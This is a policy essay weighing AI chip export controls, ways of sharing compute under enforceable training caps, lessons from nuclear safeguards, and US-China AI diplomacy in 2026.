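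A widely repeated forecast is that Chinese chips will take nearly 90% of the home market in 2026. It appears in 凤凰网's article and in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. The forecast is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's 34% share in the first half of the year. For it to hold, the market in the second half would have to be about two and a half times as large as in the first, even if foreign companies sold nothing in the second half. The two figures probably measure different things. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) gives a safer forecast, that Chinese chipmakers should expand their share significantly as Beijing pushes for self-reliance.

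The reports on quality and supply are more useful because they suggest what is holding production back. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, should go on sale in 2027 and will still trail Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that Huawei has brought the training version forward by nine months but admits that supply can't keep up with demand. Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by linking very many of them, which takes more electricity. China has that electricity. By Chhabra's figures, it added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, more than ten times what the United States added.

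Memory is another bottleneck. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026) reports that Chinese makers raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50%, as memory from global suppliers became much more expensive. Huawei is developing its own memory, and if it succeeds at scale, an enforcer would also lose the ability to check declared chips against memory deliveries.

Shortages and rising prices weaken Huang's argument in the short term, because a protected market helps Huawei only if it would otherwise struggle to find buyers. Huawei currently seems to be selling everything it can make, so allowing or withholding a few hundred thousand H200s would probably not change Chinese chip production this year. Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period, because high prices and guaranteed customers pay for new factories, and engineers improve a chip faster when many people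 use it. DeepSeek, for example, has supported Huawei's Ascend chips alongside Nvidia's since its V4 model, according to 凤凰网.

The H200 case favours Chhabra. Washington offered the chips, but Beijing limited how many its companies could import. EconoTimes reports that Nvidia couldn't sell everything its licences covered and took a $0.4 billion charge. A government that wanted to stay dependent on American chips would have let its companies buy them. Huang could fairly answer that Beijing had learned from years of controls not to rely on American supply. 凤凰网 makes much the same point, saying that Chinese customers now prefer a reliable supplier to the most powerful chip. If so, the controls have already done damage that new sales may not undo.

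A real test would require letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia chips freely for a long period. If orders for Ascend chips then fell and Huawei postponed new factories, Huang would have good evidence that sales slow the growth of a rival supplier. If Beijing kept paying for those factories while Chinese companies bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, Chhabra would be right that sales only cover the gap. The test would make an enforcer's job harder, since every chip sold during it would stay in China and shorten the breakout time.

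The two kinds of export also need separate tests. Selling finished chips might weaken Huawei's market, but selling the machines that make chips would directly help China produce more. An exporter could sell the chips, as Huang favors, and withhold the machines, as Chhabra favors. Whether this preserved the chokepoint would depend mostly on how far China can get without EUV machines. If China's output of advanced chips stayed flat for several years despite high prices and eager customers, it would be right to credit the equipment controls, and the fear that chip controls speed China up would look exaggerated. If output rose several-fold anyway, counting factories outside China would no longer be a sound basis for enforcing any cap, whatever the cause of the rise.

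## Ways to share access while keeping limits enforceable

An exporter has options between selling chips freely and refusing to sell them. It can limit how many each country gets, make every sale subject to inspections, keep the chips and rent them out, or offer only finished models. These options leave very different amounts of work to whoever enforces a cap, and they require different things of the receiving country.

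### Five arrangements compared

The scores in this table are rough judgements for a case where the enforcer is competent and the receiving government might later decide to break the limit.

| Arrangement | Counting | Locating | Checking use | Time to respond | What the country gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional chip exports | Weak after the first sale | Weak | Weak | Weak | Any number of chips, for any purpose | Only the purchase price |
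| National quotas | Fair, for legal imports | Weak | Weak | Fair if the quota is small | A fixed number of chips, for any purpose | Growth beyond the quota, and equal standing with favoured countries |
| Unlimited exports with location and use checks | Good | Good | Fair now, perhaps good in some years | Weak | As many chips as it can afford, on its own soil | Privacy in its data centres for as long as the chips work |
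| Chips in monitored centres, rented out | Good | Good | Good if the operator cooperates | Good if the centre is abroad | Compute for its own models, with little to pay upfront | Ownership, some privacy, and certainty of supply |
| Finished services only | Good | Good | Good | Good | Strong models at once, without any chips | The ability to train models, and control over price and data |

Unconditional exports give a buyer the most freedom, but only countries with enough money can use it. At the price Scher and colleagues give, about $31,000 per H100, a stock of 50,000 costs $1.6 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. Many countries that object to export controls could not afford to fill the quota the abandoned American rule gave them.

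Quotas have a different problem, which is that people need a lot of chips just to use AI. Take a country of 50 million people who each use 10,000 tokens of AI output a day. If 16 H100s produce 20,000 tokens per second, as in the earlier example of DeepSeek-R1, then

chips needed = (50 million × 10,000) ÷ (1,250 × 86,400) ≈ 4,600

where 1,250 is the tokens per second from one chip and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Allowing a little for busy hours gives 5,000 chips. If the government switched all of them to training, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in six days, but 10^26 FLOP would take about 19 months. So a quota generous enough for everyday use could support the higher cap but not the lower one. AI agents that work for hours also use far more than 10,000 tokens a day, and the quota would have to grow with them.

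Unlimited exports with checks would suit a country that wants its own data centres and has little to hide. However, Harack and colleagues estimate that reliable checks on use could be five years away. An exporter who adopted this arrangement today would deliver the chips first and rely on resident inspectors until those checks were ready.

With rented chips, the location of the data centre matters as much as the honesty of its operator. If the centre is in the receiving country, that country's government can send in the police, expel the operator and keep the chips, and the enforcer has no more time to respond than if it had sold them. Putting the centre abroad avoids this and adds little delay for users. A signal in optical fibre takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 5,000 km and back, which few people would notice in a chatbot. But the receiving country's data then falls under foreign law,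 and a foreign government can cut off the service.

Finished services are the easiest to reconcile with a cap because the receiving country never has the means to break it. The good scores apply only to that country, though, because the developer still owns many chips that somebody has to check. A country that depends entirely on services also can't have a model trained in its own languages unless a foreign company agrees to do it. Renting lets the country train such a model itself, within the cap, so it is probably the better offer for countries with their own researchers.

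### Many chips or few conditions

An export policy that allows many chips to be sold weakens enforcement differently from one that places few conditions on the buyer. Suppose one country receives 20,000 H100s with no conditions, and another receives 200,000 with inspections that account for all but 200 (0.1%) of them.

| | 20,000 chips, no conditions | 200,000 chips, 0.1% unverified |
|---|---|---|
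| Chips available for a secret run | 20,000 | 200 |
| Time for a secret run of 10^24 FLOP | 35 hours | 145 days |
| Chips available for an open violation | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Time for an open run of 10^26 FLOP | 145 days | 14.5 days |

The country with ten times as many chips would be a hundred times slower at breaking the limit in secret, but ten times faster at breaking it openly. Which country should worry an enforcer more depends on who is likely to break the limit. Good inspections do much to restrain companies, however many chips they own, because companies can't expel the inspectors. If a government expels them, the number of chips in the country matters most.

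This suggests relaxing different controls for different buyers. If a government seems reliable but its companies might cheat, an exporter can sell it many chips and insist on the inspections. If the government itself might cheat, the exporter would do better to rent it chips that stay outside its borders. Dropping the paperwork for a university that wants 16 chips does little harm, as long as nobody can combine many such batches. No choice of paperwork resolves the case of a large, powerful country that wants many chips and refuses inspectors.

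### What nuclear safeguards suggest

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is an earlier bargain of this kind. It recognised five states with nuclear weapons and required all other members to forgo them. In return, those members kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members also accepted safeguards, under which they declare their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none is missing. Of the five arrangements, the treaty most resembles unlimited exports with checks, because in principle a member that accepts the inspections may buy as many power reactors as it likes.

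The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month. This is difficult at large plants. If a plant separates 8 tonnes a year and inspectors can measure the flow only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg a year, enough for about ten bombs. A compute cap has the same problem when chip stocks are large, because a small percentage error is still a large number of chips.

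India never joined the treaty. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, and it described the test as a peaceful nuclear explosion. The supply agreement gave nobody the right to inspect the reactor, so Canada could not check whether India was keeping its promise. The American licences for H200 sales to China have a similar weakness, because they rely heavily on what exporters certify about their customers.

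After the test, seven supplier countries began meeting in London to agree on common terms of sale, so that a buyer refused by one could not go to another. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its guidelines in 1978. The Soviet Union was a founding member despite the Cold War, because it too preferred that other countries not have the bomb. A chip suppliers' group would probably need China once Huawei sells AI chips abroad in large numbers, since buyers the group refused could otherwise go to Huawei. Many developing countries resented the nuclear group as a cartel that took back rights the treaty had promised them, and they would have similar grounds to resent a group for chips.

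Since 1992 the group's members had sold reactors and fuel only to countries that put all their nuclear facilities under inspection. In 2008 they exempted India, which agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and open the civilian ones to the IAEA. The exemption let India buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons. It brought more Indian reactors under inspection, but a country that had renounced weapons in 1970 could fairly ask what it had gained by doing so.

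Inspections in Iraq had a different gap. Iraq belonged to the treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities, but they spent their time checking the material it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a research site the IAEA had been visiting, in buildings its inspectors had not entered.

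In response, the IAEA's member states agreed in 1997 on the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to the safeguards. Countries that accept it declare much more, including research, uranium mines and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice and take dust samples that may reveal undeclared work. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force.

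Chip inspections that covered only declared data centres would repeat the mistake made in Iraq, and an enforcer might have less time to correct it. The Additional Protocol came six years after the discoveries there. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed to train a given model falls more than 700-fold in that time. A chip treaty would therefore need to let inspectors look for undeclared sites from the start.

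The nuclear comparison fails because AI chips have no physical barrier between peaceful and forbidden use. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5% uranium-235, while a bomb typically uses about 90%, and getting from one to the other takes enrichment equipment that inspectors can monitor. An operator of AI chips can switch from inference to training by loading different software, then switch back before inspectors arrive. Inspectors also can't sample dust for evidence of past training, as they can for past enrichment.

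Chips are also ordinary commercial goods. Governments or closely regulated utilities control nearly all of the world's working power reactors, which number a little over 400, whereas companies buy AI chips by the hundred thousand and resell them. Chip inspectors would therefore have to deal with many more owners and trade secrets. But an AI chip loses most of its commercial value within several years, while a reactor can run for sixty, so a chip supplier can renegotiate terms much more often.

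The nuclear trade also has an equivalent of renting. In 2005 Russia agreed to supply fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor on condition that Iran return the spent fuel, which contains plutonium. Iran would get electricity without keeping the plutonium. Renting out chips similarly gives users computing power without giving them the hardware. Because software can change a chip's use so quickly, the case for suppliers keeping the hardware may be stronger than it was for fuel.

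### What countries without frontier developers want

Governments without frontier developers have been fairly clear that they want access to AI and a say in how others govern it. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution on AI capacity-building, which China had proposed and more than 140 countries co-sponsored. It calls for technical help to developing countries and for business conditions that do not discriminate between countries. Tiered export controls do discriminate in this way. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, from the same month, treats the lack of computing infrastructure as a serious obstacle and calls on member states to build up their own capacity. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, South Africa and Indonesia as well as China, called for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance and defended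 each country's right to develop and regulate its own AI.

China played a large part in negotiating these texts, and it has its own reasons to object to American controls. But the concerns about cost and dependence are older than the dispute over chips. India refused for decades to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it permanently divided countries into those that could have nuclear weapons and those that could not. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, then a senior adviser to India's prime minister, published a defence of the country's nuclear tests titled "Against Nuclear Apartheid". A treaty that let the United States and China keep their existing models and large data centres, but required everyone else to rent access, would invite the same complaint.

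Many of these governments also worry about disasters that start elsewhere. At the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and that many of the risks are international. The signatories included Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Chile and the Philippines, as well as Brazil, Indonesia and Singapore, three of the five countries for which the November 2026 American rule introduced new licensing requirements. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames American policymakers and think tanks in particular for treating AI as a contest that one side wins by reaching human-level AI first. It adds that this has profound implications for the whole world because American and Chinese companies are so far ahead of everyone else.

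A government in this position has an interest in a strict cap and might accept inspectors to get one. It would be much less likely to accept them just to buy chips, because it could agree to admit inspectors for ten years and have its supplier change the terms again within two. Since the start of 2025, the US government has announced a worldwide quota system, abandoned it, licensed exports of better chips to China, and then required new licences for exports to Brazil and Thailand.

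Some recipients already accept milder conditions. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone who exports or re-exports high-performance American AI chips from its territory to give the government 30 days' notice and obtain a permit. The rule gives officials information about resale without putting a foreign inspector in a Malaysian data centre, but it doesn't let outsiders check what the chips compute.

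Nuclear history offers several ways to make the stronger kind of inspection easier to accept:

- Inspect the powerful countries too. In the 1960s West Germany, Japan and others feared that safeguards would burden their nuclear industries and spare the American one. President Johnson offered in 1967 to open American civilian facilities to the IAEA as well. An American offer to admit inspectors to data centres in Virginia would answer much of the complaint about double standards.
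- Let neighbours do some of the inspecting. Brazil and Argentina, which had once suspected each other of seeking the bomb, set up a joint agency in 1991 whose Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine plants and whose Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian ones. The IAEA works alongside it. Southeast Asian governments might trust a similar agency for chips more than they trust BIS.
- Show inspectors only what they need. In 2004 Brazil put screens around its centrifuges at Resende to protect the design, and after a dispute the IAEA accepted an arrangement that let it follow the uranium without a full view of the machines. The on-chip FlexHEG processor could offer a similar compromise for chips.
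- Guarantee supply. The IAEA keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose supplier cuts them off for political reasons. A warehouse of chips would go out of date, so a reserve of rented compute in a neutral country would make more sense.

Governments would still want to keep some computers closed to foreigners. How many an enforcer can allow depends on the cap. If the cap were 10^26 FLOP, a treaty could let each country keep 1,000 H100s for secret work, since they would need almost eight years to reach it. However, 32 countries that pooled their allowances could reach it in 90 days. If the cap were 10^24 FLOP, 1,000 H100s could reach it in only 29 days, so any defence ministry with a modest computer room could break the limit.

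None of this is sure to work. Brazil long refused the Additional Protocol, partly because it had already given up nuclear weapons and saw no reason to accept more inspections while the nuclear powers kept their weapons. The most persuasive offer to such a country may be a vote on the cap and access to inspection results from the United States and China, since those two countries' data centres pose most of the danger it wants to avoid. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, however, begins with a council of only those two countries.

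### American and Chinese diplomacy in 2026

A treaty would need both the United States and China, which began to talk about AI risks in the autumn of 2026 while their dispute over chips grew worse. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of AI models' capabilities in three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic countries would coordinate on standards and limits, and their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance. By "pacing" Amodei means giving companies time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm that they have done so, rather than halting training.

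*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay also urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of Chinese hands, and to act against smuggling and remote access. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States wanted technological hegemony. The state-run Global Times quoted Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology commentator, who objected that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while advocating restrictions meant to slow China down.

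In November, Amodei (2026) again asked for coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The essay calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In December, Amodei said he would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). The two positions are compatible if Amodei thinks such a freeze is out of reach at present, but the December position makes verification the deciding issue, and verification requires China's consent.

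Meanwhile the two governments had started with much smaller steps. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump prefers that term for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean the dialogue is about the superintelligence that a red line would forbid. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the same two agreements and called the subject AI. Both governments planned the next round for November.

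ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, and that China's one-page statement gave few details. The incident channel could still help an enforcer. If American intelligence noticed a suspicious training run, officials could use the channel to ask about it, which is how the draft treaty's procedure begins. But the channel gives neither side a right to an answer, or to visit the data centre if the answer is unconvincing.

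Before the summit, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the dialogue establish a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. Neither requires an inspector. Agreeing on definitions would be a sensible start, since governments can hardly enforce a red line if they disagree about what crosses it. Sharing research needs more care, because a method that makes models safer may also make them more capable.

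A week after the summit, Trump seemed to reverse course. On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the rejection and a voluntary AI accord signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies. According to Amodei, a White House accord on "super intelligence" encourages steps across the industry similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. American companies might therefore accept more outside scrutiny at home, but China would not take part.

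In mid-November, the US tightened its chip controls just before the two presidents met again. Tang (2026) notes in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the new remote-access rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia. BIS issued the rule but says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it, which suggests that the decision came from well above BIS.

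Accounts of the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November differ on how far Trump and Xi agreed about AI rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump said both leaders wanted to cooperate on safety rules. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" and says the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it.

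The clearest commitment concerns weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement. That may be true, partly because the agreement requires little of either side and neither can easily check whether the other keeps it.

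Trump may be willing to make limited promises to Xi but not to accept an international regulator. This would fit the September and November statements, though the October rejection fits it less well. None of the reported commitments limits the size of a training run or requires either country to admit an inspector. Disputes over chips and export controls also remain unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, shortly before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

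### Whether chip denial and inspection can go together

Amodei's combination has a better precedent than its critics acknowledge. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. In 1987, with those restrictions in force, Washington and Moscow signed the INF Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. That same year, American politicians were demanding that Toshiba be punished because a subsidiary had sold embargoed machine tools to the Soviet Union. American inspectors were then stationed outside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors at a plant in Utah. So a country can refuse to sell technology to a rival and still station inspectors at that rival's factories.

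However, the inspectors at Votkinsk were counting missiles that the Soviet Union had openly built for itself. In the AI case, inspectors would have to count the same chips that Washington tries to keep out of China. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smuggled chips make up about a third of the AI compute in China. An honest declaration to a treaty body would therefore list hundreds of thousands of chips that are there in violation of American law. American prosecutors could use it to identify companies to pursue, and BIS could use it to identify suppliers to blacklist. Chinese officials would therefore have a strong reason to leave out the chips that an enforcer most needs to find.

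An amnesty could remove this reason. The two governments could agree that nobody may use a declaration, or anything inspectors find while checking it, to punish smuggling from before the treaty. Washington would dislike forgiving the smugglers, some of whom would keep large profits. But enforcing a compute cap requires knowing where the chips are now, and past smuggling routes matter mainly as clues to that.

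Whether Beijing would consent at all depends on more than chips. Roughly, it should accept an inspected cap if

value of American restraint + value of access offered > value of the development it gives up + cost of being inspected

The critics are right that denying China chips removes one reason for it to cooperate, but its interest in limiting American companies may be reason enough. CNAS (2025) expected a lead in compute to reinforce itself, and the gap between American and Chinese AI to widen as chip controls took effect. If Chinese leaders believe this, they have a strong reason to want a cap that stops American companies from pulling further ahead, whether or not they can buy Nvidia's chips.

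The same reasoning makes a cap less attractive to Washington. Anthropic credits export controls with protecting the democracies' lead in compute and wants democratic countries to shape the rules for AI. Bessent said American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Anyone who expects that lead to grow has less reason to accept a cap that would freeze it, unless they also think American models are dangerous. If export controls succeed, they could therefore make Beijing keener on a treaty and the White House less keen. Trump's opposition to global rules currently looks like at least as large an obstacle as China's resentment over chips.

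Bessent describes a "paucity of orders" for the H200, so chips may also be a weaker incentive than the critics suppose. But the low orders are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in exchange for inspections, because the H200 is Nvidia's second-tier chip and Washington asked for a share of the revenue instead of access to Chinese data centres. Chinese buyers might value a large and dependable supply of better chips quite differently.

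Even offering to bargain over export controls does some damage. The Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of chipmaking machines partly at American request, and they lose business as a result. If they expect Washington to trade away its own controls for a better tariff deal, they have less reason to keep theirs, and companies have a reason to protect their Chinese business until the rules are relaxed. A narrow offer tied only to a specific inspection right would do less damage than a hint that everything is negotiable.

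Renting chips to Chinese companies would be the safest offer of this kind. The United States could license a monitored data centre in a third country that both governments trust, and let Chinese companies rent chips better than the H200 there, up to the cap. In return, inspectors would visit a random sample of large data centres in both China and the United States, under the amnesty. Washington would keep withholding chipmaking machines and would add no chips to the stock inside China, so breakout time there would stay the same. The remote-access rule allows this, since BIS can grant licences case by case. If Beijing rejected such an offer even with reciprocal inspections, it would be hard to argue that chip denial was what prevented an agreement.
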